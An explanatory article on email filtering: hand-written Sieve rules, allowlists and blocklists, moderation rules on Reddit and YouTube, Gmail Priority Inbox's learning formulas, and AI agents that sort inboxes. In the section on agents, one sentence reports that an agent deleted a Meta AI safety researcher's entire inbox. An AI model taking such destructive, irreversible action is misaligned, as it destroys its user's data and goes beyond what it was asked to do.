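# Filter rules written by users and learned filtering in AI inboxes

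## Three ways to sort an inbox

An email filter is software that decides what happens to a message before its recipient reads it. The most familiar kind moves spam to a separate folder. Mail services also let users write their own sorting rules, and rank mail by how important a model predicts it to be. By late 2026, several companies offered AI agents that sort mail according to a request in ordinary language. All of these methods perform triage, which means deciding whether to show, flag, answer, archive or delete each incoming message. They differ in how well they do this and in how much the inbox's owner can find out about what they hid and what they will do with the next message.

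### From delivery to the screen

*Internet Mail Architecture* (Crocker, 2009) describes the route a message takes through several computers to reach its reader. The sender's mail program hands the message to a submission server, transfer servers relay it across the internet, and a delivery agent at the recipient's provider accepts it and puts it in the mailbox. The recipient's mail program, which may be a phone app or a web page such as Gmail's, fetches it from there. The message travels in an envelope of addressing data and has two parts, a header with labelled fields such as From, To and Subject, and a body.

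Filtering can happen at many points along this route. According to Crocker, rules in Sieve, a small language for sorting mail, typically run when a message is delivered. An agent usually starts later, once the message is in the mailbox and the agent's software receives a notification about it. That software has the owner's permission to use the account.

In an ordinary account, the spam check comes before the user's own sorting. Google's check is a machine-learning system that Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen called a success story of the technique in *The War Against Spam*. Yih, Goodman and Hulten (2006) observed that users worry much more about losing good mail than about receiving junk, so most spam filters are set to hide very little good mail and let some spam through. The two training methods they proposed, one of which counts good mail more heavily than spam, cut missed spam by up to 40%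 without hiding any more good mail.

A message that passes the spam check can appear in the inbox as usual, or a filter can label it or rank it, which moves it up or down the list. Google's *Create rules to filter your emails* lists labelling, archiving, deleting, starring and forwarding as the actions available in a Gmail rule. Bard College's *Filtering messages in Gmail* adds others, including marking a message as read and "Never send it to Spam", which lets a user's rule override the spam check. Archiving takes a message out of the inbox but keeps it in the account, where users can still find it if they know to search for it. Deleting a message can remove it permanently. A message marked as read stays in the list but loses the bold type of an unread message, so it is easier to overlook.

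### Rules, learned filters and agents

A filter rule is a condition and an action that the user writes, such as "if the sender is my landlord, apply the label Lease". The mail service carries out the rule exactly as written. A learned filter is a model that scores each message using weights fitted to what the user opened or labelled in the past, and treats the message as important if the score passes a threshold. An agent uses a language model to read each message alongside an instruction in ordinary language, such as "tell me about anything urgent from the landlord", and interprets the instruction anew each time.

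Working systems mix these methods, and the mix is not always obvious from the outside. *Measure Before You Train* (2026) examines Foyer, an inbox agent that its owner runs at home and uses daily. Lists and rules removed newsletters, automated senders and the owner's own mail, and a language model decided only which project a message belonged to. Foyer also displayed a type and an urgency for each message. Its documentation gave the impression that a model produced them, and only reading the code showed that they came from simple rules of thumb. Those rules could not produce the type "client", yet 32 of the 231 emails in one test set carried it, because an earlier language-model classifier had left its labels in the database. If a system's builder has to read the code to learn which kind of filter is sorting the mail, an ordinary user of a commercial product has little chance of telling from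 the screen.

### Language models, prompts and context windows

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a large language model, roughly, as an AI model that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can generate, translate or summarise text. The model's output depends on its weights, which are numerical settings that training adjusts repeatedly. Nobody writes these settings by hand, and they don't read as rules.

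The prompt is the input to the model. For an inbox, it would normally contain the user's instruction and the message to sort. It would often also contain text that the user may never see from the operator, the company that deploys the agent. Everything the model can refer to while it produces an answer has to fit in its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, compares this window to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the model's training data.

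Developers measure the context window in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. At that rate, one million tokens is about 2,500 pages, and a week of 200 one-page emails would fill 8% of the window. Space runs short when an agent works for weeks and the window also holds attachments, old threads and a record of the agent's earlier steps. The usual remedy is context compaction, in which the software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary.

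A language model alone only produces output such as text. Developers make it an agent by connecting it to tools, using code that Bengio and colleagues call scaffolding, so that it can pursue a goal with little human help. In an inbox, the tools might search, label, archive and send messages. The software puts the instruction and the new message into a prompt, and the model outputs a decision or a request to use a tool. The software carries out any request and feeds the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. The tools determine how much damage a mistake can do. In February 2026, an agent deleted the entire inbox of an AI safety researcher at Meta (Goldman, 2026), which an agent that can only send alerts could not do.

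In TechRadar's *I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went*, Eric Hal Schwartz tried a fairly harmless form of AI inbox sorting for an afternoon. He connected ChatGPT to his Gmail account and asked it to tell him about any email that required action or came from a family member, and to draft a reply. A trigger determines when ChatGPT starts work, and the prompt determines what it does. Users can narrow the trigger by sender or subject, which effectively makes it a filter rule. Schwartz left it open to every new message, so the selection depended entirely on how the model interpreted his prompt.

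### An inbox of 200 messages

The three kinds of filter are easier to compare using an imaginary inbox, which belongs to a parent who rents her home and gets 200 messages a week.

| Messages | Number per week | Number that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk mail | 150 | 0 |
| Her child's school | 12 | 8 |
| Her lease | 6 | 6 |
| Other people | 32 | 6 |
| **Total** | **200** | **20** |

Her wish is "show me what I need to answer, and anything about the lease or the school that matters".

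The bulk mail makes up three quarters of the total, and she wants none of it. The lease messages are also simple to sort, as long as a filter can recognize them. The school's messages are harder because she wants only eight of the twelve. A changed pick-up time matters to her even though it needs no answer, but next month's lunch menu doesn't. The six messages from other people may have nothing in common except that somebody is waiting for a reply.

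Twelve school messages is a modest number. *AI Bot Cuts School Email Volume 97% to One Daily Digest* (Cross, 2026) describes how Geoff Cox, an engineering leader in Seattle, built an AI bot to condense the more than 30 school messages his family was getting each week into a digest.

### Precision, recall and the messages nobody sees

Precision and recall measure how well a filter serves her. Precision is the share of the messages the filter showed that she wanted to see, and recall is the share of the messages she wanted to see that the filter showed.

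precision = wanted messages shown ÷ all messages shown

recall = wanted messages shown ÷ all wanted messages

Suppose a user receives 200 messages, 20 of which matter, and a filter shows her 25, including 16 that matter. Precision is 16/25, or 64%, and recall is 16/20, or 80%. She sees nine messages she didn't need and misses four that she did. A filter that shows everything has perfect recall but only 10% precision. A filter that hides everything is right about 180 of the 200 messages, so it is 90% accurate but useless. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure when most mail is unwanted.

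(Spam researchers usually count from the other side. For them a "positive" is a message the filter calls spam, so a false positive is a good message wrongly hidden. In the parent's inbox that same error lowers recall.)

She is much more likely to notice the unneeded messages that the filter showed her than the needed ones it hid. She sees all nine unneeded messages, and each takes her a few seconds. The four she needed are among 175 hidden messages, and nothing on the screen points to them. A spot check could easily miss them. If she opened 20 of the hidden messages at random, there would be a 61% chance that she found none of the four, and she might well conclude that the filter was working perfectly.

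Virus Bulletin's *More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering* (2008) reports a poll of more than 1,000 visitors to a computer security website, in which 52% said they regularly looked through the spam folder for good mail and 12% said they never did. Visitors to such a site are probably more careful than most. Google's users rarely felt a need to check, and Taylor and colleagues took this to show that the spam filter seldom hid good mail. The inference has some merit, since people who kept losing mail would hear about it from the senders and start looking. But checking would be just as rare if users had simply stopped looking, and those users are the least likely to discover a loss.

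The filter also lacks information. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) covers systems that find out whether they were right only about the items they let through, as happens when users never open the spam folder. Some classical methods update only after a known mistake, so they can't learn from wrongly hidden messages that the user never reports. According to the paper, this can severely degrade their performance. The paper's remedies still require labels from the user, but aim to reduce the number needed.

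Agents have not removed this problem. Cross reports that one of the failures that mattered with Cox's bot was a digest that skipped a source without any notice. A parent reading it could not tell whether the source had been skipped or had no news that day. Cox wrote a rule for each failure and had automated checks enforce several of the rules. Schwartz got three alerts in his afternoon, one of them for a bank message that needed no response. By going back and opening the inbox, he also found two emails that he might have wanted to deal with earlier, though neither was pressing.

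### Leaving the inbox to an agent

Some people stop checking their inbox once AI agents sort it for them. Siegler (2026), in *Blame My AI Agent*, published on November 25, describes handing over an inbox that he used to clear every day by "snoozing" messages, or hiding them until later. He suspected that he was spending more time managing email than answering it. Now Meta's Muse, OpenAI's ChatGPT Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet each give him a morning summary of the key things in his inbox, and a page he built in Muse lists what he needs to answer, with any deadlines. He considers Google's assistant weaker, even though Google runs Gmail and has its own "AI Inbox". He rejects the replies that the agents draft because he wants to know what goes out in his name, but he lets them decide whether a message needs a reply. He kept checking the inbox himself at first, but after a few months he was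 comfortable giving that up.

One reason to hand email over to AI is its volume. Voorhees (2026), in *How Agents Changed The Way I Manage Email*, recalls a "tidal wave" of AI-generated pitches that year. Voorhees and Siegler both write about technology for a living, and Siegler was comparing the three products, so neither is a typical user.

Siegler thinks the agents are very good at picking out what matters, but he doesn't say how much they missed, and he now has little way to find out. Running three of them helps somewhat, because he can see when Duet flags a message that Muse leaves out. If all three leave it out, he will probably learn of it only when the sender writes again or asks him in person. He suggests using the excuse that the AI agent didn't flag it.

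## Rules that users write

A filter rule tests one or more fields of a message, such as the sender or the subject, and acts on the message if it matches. Rules run in order, so an earlier rule may already have dealt with a message before a later one applies. A default decides what happens to mail that no rule matches. Anyone with the rules and a message can work out the result by hand. Predicting what the rules will do to future mail is much harder, and this causes much of the trouble people have with rules.

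### A short script in Sieve

Guenther and Showalter (2008), in *Sieve*, define the small mail-sorting language of that name, in which the tests, actions, order and default are all easy to see. The parent with the imaginary inbox of 200 messages a week might write this:

```
require "fileinto";

if anyof (address :domain :is "from" "school.example",
          header :contains "subject" "lease") {
    keep;
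} else {
    fileinto "Later";
}
```

The first line declares that the script uses "fileinto", an optional feature that puts a message in a named folder. The address test compares the part of the sender's address after the @ sign with the school's domain. The header test looks for "lease" in the subject line, in upper or lower case. "Anyof" means that a message stays in the inbox if either test succeeds. Otherwise it goes to a folder called Later. A message from the landlord headed "Lease renewal" fails the address test but passes the header test, so it stays in the inbox. One headed "Your tenancy" fails both and goes to Later.

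Sieve's basic tests cover addresses, other header fields, message size, and the envelope, but not the words in the body. A script can therefore search the body for a question that needs an answer only if the server supports an extension that adds such a test.

Without the "else" line, all 200 messages would stay in the parent's inbox and the script would have no visible effect, because Sieve keeps any message that a script has not filed, forwarded or thrown away. Guenther and Showalter call this the "implicit keep" and justify it by experience with earlier filtering systems, where people who wrote scripts tended to miss cases. Similarly, if a script fails while it is running, the server has to stop, tell the user and keep the message. By adding "else", the parent has replaced the safe default of keeping messages with one that hides any she forgot to mention in the script.

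Sieve's base language has no loops or functions. Its designers wanted a mail server to be able to run scripts safely for people who aren't allowed to run their own programs on it, and they wanted to make anything more complex than a simple mail filter impossible. Without loops, each command runs at most once per message, so a script always ends and a user's mistake can't tie up the server. A reader can also follow any message through the script from top to bottom. Users can still create a loop outside the script, for example by having two accounts forward mail to each other, so the standard requires servers to detect such loops and limit forwarding.

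The language is otherwise cautious, but its "discard" action is dangerous because it throws a message away and the standard forbids the server to notify the sender. Guenther and Showalter give the example of students who leave themselves logged in at a public computer lab and later find that somebody has changed their script to just "discard". The standard allows a server to protect them by keeping discarded mail for a while or by refusing scripts that throw out everything, but does not require either.

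### Letting mail through or holding it back

A keyword mute hides any item that contains a listed word, and a blocklist hides items from listed senders. Both let everything else through. An allowlist lets through what is on the list and, when a user filters by it alone, holds back the rest.

YouTube's blocked-words setting is a keyword mute. A video creator lists words or phrases, and YouTube removes any comment that contains one or holds it for the creator to review. Unpleasant comments that contain none of the listed terms still pass this filter.

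ChatGPT's email trigger can serve as an allowlist. A user who limits it to three senders will get alerts only about those three. Gmail's "Never send it to Spam" is a milder allowlist, since mail from everyone else still goes through the usual spam check.

Blocklists and allowlists lead to opposite mistakes with new senders. A blocklist lets a new advertiser through, but the user sees the advertisement and can block the sender. An allowlist holds back mail from a new doctor's office, and the user doesn't see it. A blocklist therefore improves through use as long as the user keeps adding to it, while an allowlist improves only if the user checks the held mail or hears from someone still waiting for an answer.

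### The school-or-lease rule on 200 messages

The parent's rule is an allowlist that shows her only messages that come from the school's domain or have "lease" in the subject. In a typical week, it shows her all 12 messages from the school, eight of which matter, and four of the six about her lease, all of which matter. It misses the other two lease messages because they say "tenancy" instead. In total, it shows her 16 messages, 12 of which matter.

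precision = 12 ÷ 16 = 75%

recall = 12 ÷ 20 = 60%

She misses eight messages, the two about her tenancy and the six from other people who are waiting for a reply. The table compares the rule with some alternatives, including a blocklist that is assumed to cover the senders of 120 of her 150 bulk messages and nobody she wants to hear from.

| Filter | Shown | Shown and wanted | Precision | Recall |
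|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 20 | 10% | 100% |
| Blocklist of bulk senders | 80 | 20 | 25% | 100% |
| School or "lease" | 16 | 12 | 75% | 60% |
| School, "lease" or "tenancy" | 18 | 14 | 78% | 70% |
| The same, plus everyone in "other people" | 50 | 20 | 40% | 100% |

Adding "tenancy" improves both figures. To catch the last six messages, she would have to let in all 32 from other people, because nothing in the header distinguishes a neighbour who needs an answer by Friday from one who is passing on a joke. She would also have to know those people's addresses in advance. The school's messages present a similar problem on a smaller scale. A rule that required "pick-up" in the subject would remove the lunch menus, but also any message about a school closure.

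The 50-message result, with nothing missing, may still be the best in the table for her. It cuts her reading by three quarters, and she can scan 50 subject lines in a few minutes. People often judge a filter by how clean the inbox looks, which would favor the 16-message version.

### How rules go wrong

The calculation above treats "lease" as a whole word, but the script uses Sieve's "contains", which matches those letters anywhere, including in "please" and "release". "Please rate your purchase" and "New release: winter boots" would therefore stay in the parent's inbox. If ten bulk messages a week had subjects like these, the original rule would show 26 messages and its precision would fall from 75% to 46%. Sieve can also match patterns with wildcards, but a pattern that requires a space on both sides of "lease" misses subjects that begin or end with the word. The parent would need four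 patterns to cover the beginning, middle and end of the line and the word on its own, and "Lease: please sign" still wouldn't match any of them because of the colon.

This sort of accident has happened since the earliest email rules. Mackay, Malone and colleagues (1989) describe one in *How Do Experienced Information Lens Users Use Rules?* A rule that looked for "AI" among the recipients, meant to find several mailing lists on artificial intelligence, also picked up a list called Sailing because its name contains those letters.

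Different wording can cause the opposite error, where a rule misses a relevant message. The parent can add "tenancy" once she knows about it, but the landlord may write "the flat", "your renewal" or "Thursday". Because it is hard to think of every variant in advance, rule writers in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, a 2024 comparison of filtering methods, had a language model that suggested similar phrases.

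Rules also go out of date. Cohen's 1996 paper *Learning Rules that Classify E-Mail* gives an example rule that recognizes calls for conference papers partly by "cfp" and "95" in the subject line, and points out that somebody would soon have to change "95" to "96". The parent's rule can expire too, though less visibly, because it depends on the school keeping its domain. If the school moves its announcements to an outside mailing service with a different address, the rule keeps running without an error and all 12 messages go to Later.

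Rules can also fail because of their order, as the longest example script in the Sieve standard shows. Its imaginary user has the address me@example.com. After handling one mailing list, the script keeps all mail to or from anyone at example.com, and only then checks for spam, using subject patterns such as "make money fast". Because the user's own address is at example.com, the script keeps a "make money fast" message with that address in the To field in the inbox and never tests it for spam. Each rule does what its comment says, and the fault appears only when one follows a message through the rules in order. If people who design a filtering language can publish an example like this, a parent with a dozen rules will probably have a few such conflicts too.

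The From field holds whatever the sender's software puts in it, so a fraudster can write the school's address there and pass the parent's test. Sieve has an optional test for the envelope address, but the sending side supplies that address too, and neither test checks that the address is genuine. The mail service's spam check may catch the forgery, but a rule with "Never send it to Spam" would turn off that protection for the addresses a fraudster would most like to imitate. Sieve's address test ignores the display name, the part of the From line where anyone can call themselves "School Office", but a header test for "school" in the From line would accept it.

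### What people did with rules for email

The Information Lens, a 1980s prototype, let office workers sort mail by filling in a form with boxes for the sender, recipient, subject and text. An early description in the conference proceedings *CHI '86* (1986) presents its if-then rules as a technique borrowed from artificial intelligence. Mackay and colleagues followed its use for eighteen months at a corporate research laboratory where people received 30 to 35 messages a day. They looked closely at 13 volunteers who had each used the latest version for at least three months.

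These 13 people had written 190 rules, between 2 and 35 each. None reported difficulty writing rules, including those who could not program. Just over half of the rules dealt with mailing lists. Only 13% of the rules checked for the user's own name or address, but 85% of the users had at least one such rule, which separated mail sent to them personally from mail sent to a group. Nearly all of this sorting is by source or addressee, which can be read from the header.

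Users were careful about deletion. About a fifth of the rules deleted messages, mostly from mailing lists of little interest, and 60% of these rules tested more than one field, compared with 32% of the rules that moved mail to a folder. When a deletion rule named a person, the user had narrowed it so that it would not remove private messages from that person. The software also displayed deleted messages with a line through them before removing them, and one user said he occasionally spotted one worth a look.

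Users with more rules were not more satisfied, and some of the most satisfied had between two and four. One man had let his inbox grow to more than 1,100 messages and at first refused to let any rule act on new mail. Before a trip he wrote two rules, one that put personally addressed mail in a priority folder and another that sent everything about a conference to its administrator. He kept both when he came back and said they had changed his life. He regularly read only the priority folder, which was in effect an allowlist, and read the inbox when he got the chance.

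The study shows that office workers can write useful rules, but it is weaker evidence of how many would choose to. The participants were volunteers at a laboratory with long experience of email, and the researchers left out people who had stopped using the system. Most of those people had changed to workstations that could not run it, but two said it wasn't useful enough. One of the two had solved her problem by leaving most of her mailing lists. The researchers also didn't count the wanted messages that rules hid. In explaining Sieve's design, Guenther and Showalter mention that many people at Carnegie Mellon University filed mail automatically once they could, but many others never used the university's filtering language because it was hard to set up.

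Ishmail, a mail reader that some of Cohen's colleagues had built, let users define an ordered list of mailboxes, each with a rule. A new message went into the first mailbox whose rule accepted it, and the last mailbox, "misc", accepted everything. Cohen found that several users had set up mailboxes for subjects they cared about but given them empty or very rough rules, and moved the messages in by hand. Difficulty with the rule language can't explain this. They usually did it because Ishmail could archive a mailbox automatically at set intervals, and they wanted this for kinds of mail that they found hard to describe in a rule.

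All of these people were computer scientists, one of them a specialist in the computer processing of language, and all had written other rules by hand. Cohen thought the categories they sorted by hand were probably hard to express as rules. The categories themselves support him, although laziness may also have played a part, since dragging twelve messages takes less effort than writing and testing a rule. Cohen took eleven of the categories from three users to test programs that learn rules from examples, and gave them general names to protect the users' privacy. One is "personal" and another is "todo", which held 12 messages, against 1,763 that the same user had left in "misc". The "todo" category is close to the parent's "what I need to answer", and a group of experts sorted such mail by hand even though they had a flexible rule language.

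### Rules that moderate Reddit and YouTube

Most of the later research on handwritten filters comes from social media, where people write rules to control what others post. The best-studied example is AutoModerator, which volunteer moderators use on Reddit, a site made up of discussion communities. Chad Birch, one of those moderators, created it in 2013, and Reddit adopted it across the site in 2015. An AutoModerator rule has checks and actions. Checks can look for words or patterns in a title or body, and can also use facts such as the age of the poster's account or the number of complaints about a post. *ModSandbox* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that AutoModerator removed about 103.6 million items in 2021, 58.9% of everything moderators removed.

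For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for more than a year and interviewed 16 others. They found that moderators relied heavily on AutoModerator. According to an account of the study in MIT Technology Review, *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019), the tool finds listed swear words without fail. It could not examine images, so Robert Peck, who moderated two large picture communities, had it check titles for habits of spam accounts, such as frequent use of parentheses. The same account describes the tool's usual failure. When people wanted to discuss a politician's offensive remark, AutoModerator flagged their posts for quoting it, and they had to ask a moderator to restore the posts.

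Song and colleagues surveyed 50 Reddit moderators and interviewed five of them at length about how they maintain their rules. The moderators had no way to estimate what a rule would do before they switched it on. Two of them used fake accounts to submit test posts, but a few invented posts are a poor sample of what a community writes. Once a rule was running, they had difficulty finding posts it had wrongly removed. One moderator said he wouldn't see these unless he searched the log, which he didn't do very often. When they found a mistake, they often could not tell how to change the rule. One expert user said AutoModerator sometimes flagged comments in which he could not work out which word had triggered the rule.

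These moderators had full access to their own rules, and most edited them regularly, but they could read every line and still not know which innocent posts had disappeared. An inbox owner is worse off in one respect, because a Reddit user whose post vanishes may notice and complain, while the sender of an email that goes to Later has no sign that anything happened to it.

Creators who filter the comments on their own videos describe similar trouble. ADL, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, interviewed 19 of them between October 2020 and April 2021 and examined the word filters on six large platforms. Most of these filters were little more than a text box. One creator's list for YouTube had grown to over 100 phrases, including alternative spellings to catch people evading it. Three of the 19 used no word filter because they feared it would hide too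 many harmless comments. Another creator looked at the comments YouTube had held back, found people "talking about normal stuff", and left them there because she lacked the energy to go through them. Creators also couldn't see what effect their filters had, which made this worse, and twelve of the 19 wanted to see how many comments each filter caught. On many platforms users can't search their own list of rules, according to Shagun Jhaver in Rutgers' *FilterBuddy tool is designed to protect minority content creators from online hate*.

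Some of these problems can't be fixed with a longer list of words. *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of how disabled people deal with hate on social media, describes a woman who had posted about chronic illness and kept getting comments advertising a doctor's herbal cures. She muted "herbal", then worried that she would lose genuine comments about herbal tea. Most people in the study had never used word filters, and those who had were mostly creators. One of them called the work laborious because she was constantly adding variations. Another entered the words of a comment that a pornographic account kept posting, but the comments continued.

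Word filters also don't account for who is speaking. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023) reports that users found word filters easy to understand, but that a filter meant for outsiders would also silence well-meaning conversation inside a community that uses the same words about itself. A rule language with more fields could help. AutoModerator, for example, can combine a word with facts about the author. Extra fields would not help a creator in *Promptimizer* (2025) who wanted to find sarcastic comments. He and other creators were trying Puffin, a tool that goes beyond YouTube's list of blocked words. Another creator, who makes videos about natural disasters, used Puffin to track people pushing conspiracy theories and said YouTube's own settings mostly caught common negative comments.

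The most practical remedy in this research is to test a rule on old material first. FilterBuddy, a prototype that came out of the interviews with the 19 creators, shows which past comments a new phrase would have caught. One creator decided not to block a swear word after seeing that the rule would have removed her friend's jokes. Song and colleagues built a similar test area for AutoModerator that also flags posts a rule may have wrongly caught or missed. Ten moderators who tried it wrote more precise rules and found likely errors more easily. The parent could do much the same with last month's mail, where she already knows which messages mattered. Ten minutes of this would turn up both "please" and "tenancy", but it would not show her that the school is about to change its mailing service.

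Some disputes would remain even with perfect testing. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where Reddit's moderators disagreed and found that almost half involved an automated decision. That figure alone doesn't show that rules cause more disputes than people do, because automation makes so many of the decisions. The paper also found that disputed cases are inherently harder to judge than others, and that even the best language models struggled with them.

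Reddit is nevertheless moving this work to a language model. In August 2026 it announced Rules Hub, which judges posts by the intent of a community's rule rather than a list of words. According to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026), Rules Hub and two other new systems will eventually replace AutoModerator's enforcement tools, after tests in more than 700 communities. Social Media Today quotes Reddit's promise that moderators will be able to preview Rules Hub before they enable it and read logs afterwards. The moderators in Song's interviews already had a log of AutoModerator's actions, but no way to test a rule in advance. AutoModerator's other functions will stay, and Reddit says it won't change any community's existing enforcement until it has tested the replacements with moderators.

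## How learned filters rank mail

The computer scientists whose mail Cohen collected sorted some messages by hand because they found the category hard to describe in a rule. A learned filter doesn't need that description because it learns from what people did with earlier mail, so it can pick up patterns that nobody would think of writing down. But it predicts behaviour rather than importance, and people open a good deal of mail that doesn't matter to them.

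Gmail's Priority Inbox, which Google introduced in 2010, is still a useful example because its engineers published the formulas and some of the results. The help pages for today's filters don't provide comparable detail.

### What Priority Inbox predicts

Gmail can't observe importance directly, so a filter that learns without asking its users for labels needs a stand-in. Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, in *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, describe the one Google chose, which is whether the user acts on a message within a set time after it arrives. Opening the message counts as acting on it. So does replying to it or correcting the filter by hand. The model predicts

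p = probability that the user acts on the message between T-min and T-max after delivery, given the message's features and a chance to see it

The lower limit, T-min, is less than 24 hours and gives people time to react before the system counts a message as ignored. The upper limit is measured in days, because Google has to store the features of every message until then. The model learns nothing from people who take longer than that to deal with their mail.

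The system also checks when the user was last active in Gmail and ignores messages the user has had no opportunity to see. Otherwise, if the user took a week's holiday, the model would learn that everything that arrived that week was unimportant.

### From features to a score

The model uses many hundreds of features. Social features measure how much the sender and recipient interact, for example the share of the sender's mail that the recipient reads. Content features identify headers and recent words that correlate with whether the recipient acts on a message. Thread features record what the user has already done in the conversation, such as starting it. Label features record the labels that the user's filter rules apply. If a user has a rule that labels her landlord's mail, the learned filter can use that label as evidence when ranking that mail.

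Each feature has a weight in a global model, which Google fits to everyone's mail, and another in the user's personal model. The method, logistic regression, adds up the weights of the features and turns the total into a probability:

s = (f₁g₁ + … + fₙgₙ) + (f₁w₁ + … + fₙ₊ₖwₙ₊ₖ)

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

Here f is the value of a feature, g its global weight and w its personal weight. The first bracket is the global score and the second is the personal score, which includes k features not in the global model. Google holds the global weights fixed while it updates a personal model, so the personal weights reflect only how one user differs from the rest. A new user, about whom Google knows little, gets roughly the ranking the global model would give.

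Suppose the school sends the parent a notice about a changed pick-up time. It looks like an automatic announcement, which most Gmail users ignore, and its global score is −0.8. That score alone would give a 31% probability that she acts on it. But she reads most of what the school sends, so the personal score is +1.5. The total is s = 0.7, which gives p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.7)), or about 67%.

The model now estimates the odds that she will act on the notice at two to one, a probability of about 67%. If her threshold is s = 1.0, equivalent to 73%, the filter leaves the notice off her list of important mail. A threshold of s = 0.5, or about 62%, would put it on the list.

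### Learning from each message

Once the time is up, the system compares its prediction with what the user did. The error is 1 − p if she acted on the message and −p if she didn't. Each message then changes her personal weights once, according to this formula:

change in wᵢ = fᵢ × sign(error) × max(|error| − ε, 0) ÷ (‖f‖² + 1/(2C))

The tolerance ε stops the system from reacting to small errors. The term ‖f‖² is the sum of the squared feature values, which for yes-or-no features is the number of features present. C controls how much one message can change the weights. Google sets C higher for manual corrections than for ordinary actions, and higher for new users so that their models learn quickly.

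Suppose the school's notice has ten yes-or-no features, ε is 0.1 and 1/(2C) is 10. If the parent opens the notice, the error is 0.33, and the next message with the same features will score 0.82 instead of 0.7. If she ignores it, the error is −0.67, and the next one will score 0.42. Ignoring one notice lowers the score more than opening two raises it, because the model predicted that she would open it and larger errors change the weights more. If she marks the notice as important by hand, and C is ten times higher for such corrections, the next one will score 0.91.

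The same message also updates the global model once. Google runs the updates in batches, since fetching and saving a separate model for every message would be too slow with millions of users.

### A threshold for each user

Aberdeen and colleagues could not work out the right threshold from users' behaviour, because users varied widely in how much important mail they wanted to see and nothing they did with their mail predicted it. Users also disagreed about whether it was worse to miss an important message or to see an unimportant one. Google therefore relied on some help from users. When someone marked several messages as important, or several as unimportant, the system moved that person's threshold without waiting for the next batch of updates.

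This adjustment is imprecise because it applies to all of a user's mail. If the parent marks a few of the school's hidden messages as important and her threshold drops from 1.0 to 0.6, the next pick-up notice will get through, but so will everything else that scores above 0.6, including mail unrelated to the school.

### How well it worked

Priority Inbox classified 80% of messages correctly in a control group, give or take five percentage points, when measured against its own target. Accuracy was two or three points higher among people actively using the feature. The engineers attributed the difference to presentation bias, in which the way the filter displays mail affects what people do with it. People are more likely to open a message at the top of the screen, which then makes the filter's ranking appear correct.

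The filter left out mail that people acted on at three to four times the rate at which it promoted mail they ignored. The paper doesn't give the share of mail that users acted on, but if it was 30%, these figures would mean that the filter left out about 40% of that mail and wrongly promoted about 11% of the rest. Most spam filters are more likely to let junk through than to block wanted mail, but leaving out a message does less harm in Priority Inbox, because the message stays in the inbox and only loses its place among the important mail.

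A second test used 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand as important or unimportant.

| Filter | Error on marked messages |
|---|---|
| Global model alone | 45% |
| With personal models | 38% |
| With personal models and personal thresholds | 31% |

Half of the improvement on this test came from the thresholds, which improved results as much as all the personal weights combined. Each user's threshold is a single number that Google could set only with the user's help.

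The 31% error and the 80% accuracy come from different samples, so they aren't necessarily inconsistent. People mostly mark a message when the filter has got it wrong, so marked messages are harder than ordinary mail. This probably makes the full system look worse than it was, since users were largely correcting its mistakes.

Google also compared employees who used Priority Inbox with employees who didn't but received similar amounts of mail. The roughly 2,000 users spent 6% less time reading mail overall and 13% less time reading unimportant mail. For somebody who reads email for an hour a day, 6% is less than four minutes. The paper doesn't mention random assignment, so some of the difference may come from who chose to use the feature.

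### Why opening a message is a poor sign of its importance

Priority Inbox treated opening a message as a strong sign of importance. Aberdeen and colleagues acknowledged that many users open a lot of mail that is "interesting" rather than "important", and that they also read messages they admit are unimportant. When the filter left out such a message, the test counted a mistake even though the user would have agreed with the filter. The 80% therefore measures how well the model predicts clicks, and its accuracy on what people consider important could be higher or lower.

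If the parent opens all twelve school messages each week to find out which ones matter, her behaviour gives the model no basis for ranking a pick-up change above a lunch menu. The learned filter would then do no better on this mail than her rule for the school's domain, which also let in all twelve. She may also get all she needs from the subject line of an important message, such as "School closed on Monday", and leave it unopened, in which case the model may count it as ignored.

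Replies are a better guide to what she needs to answer. The model can learn whom she usually writes back to, which could help it rank the 32 messages from other people that contained nothing her rules could match. But it may also rank a neighbour's jokes too high because she always answers that neighbour, and rank the pick-up notice too low because she would never reply to it.

Learned filters are also subject to presentation bias, because a message's rank affects whether the user notices it. Suppose the filter wrongly ranks a message low and a user overlooks it. If she was active in Gmail that day, the system can count the message as ignored, on the assumption that she had a chance to see it. This lowers the score of the next similar message, which can make the same mistake more likely.

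A learned filter also has little evidence for ranking rare mail. A new doctor's office has no history with the parent, so the filter ranks its first message using the global model and any wording the message shares with mail she has acted on before.

### Gmail in late 2026

Gmail still marks messages as important or not. Google's *Importance markers in Gmail* lists signals much like those it used in 2010: whom the user emails and how often, which messages the user opens, answers, stars, archives or deletes, and keywords in the mail the user usually reads. It doesn't give the signals' weights or the threshold for marking a message important.

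AI Inbox, a newer feature, uses Google's Gemini language model to produce a separate page that lists suggested to-dos, such as a bill with its due date, and summarizes topics to catch up on, such as a trip or a purchase. According to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, the signals it uses to identify who matters to the user include the people the user emails often, the contacts list, and relationships it can infer from the content of messages. The engineers of Priority Inbox would have been familiar with the first two signals, but inferring relationships from content requires software that can interpret text.

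Google's *Here’s how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (2026) states that the company doesn't train Gemini on personal emails and that Gemini in Gmail keeps no data after it finishes a task. If so, the information AI Inbox uses about a user's habits must come from records that Gmail keeps, such as who writes to whom, or from messages that Gemini reads again for each task, rather than from Gemini's weights.

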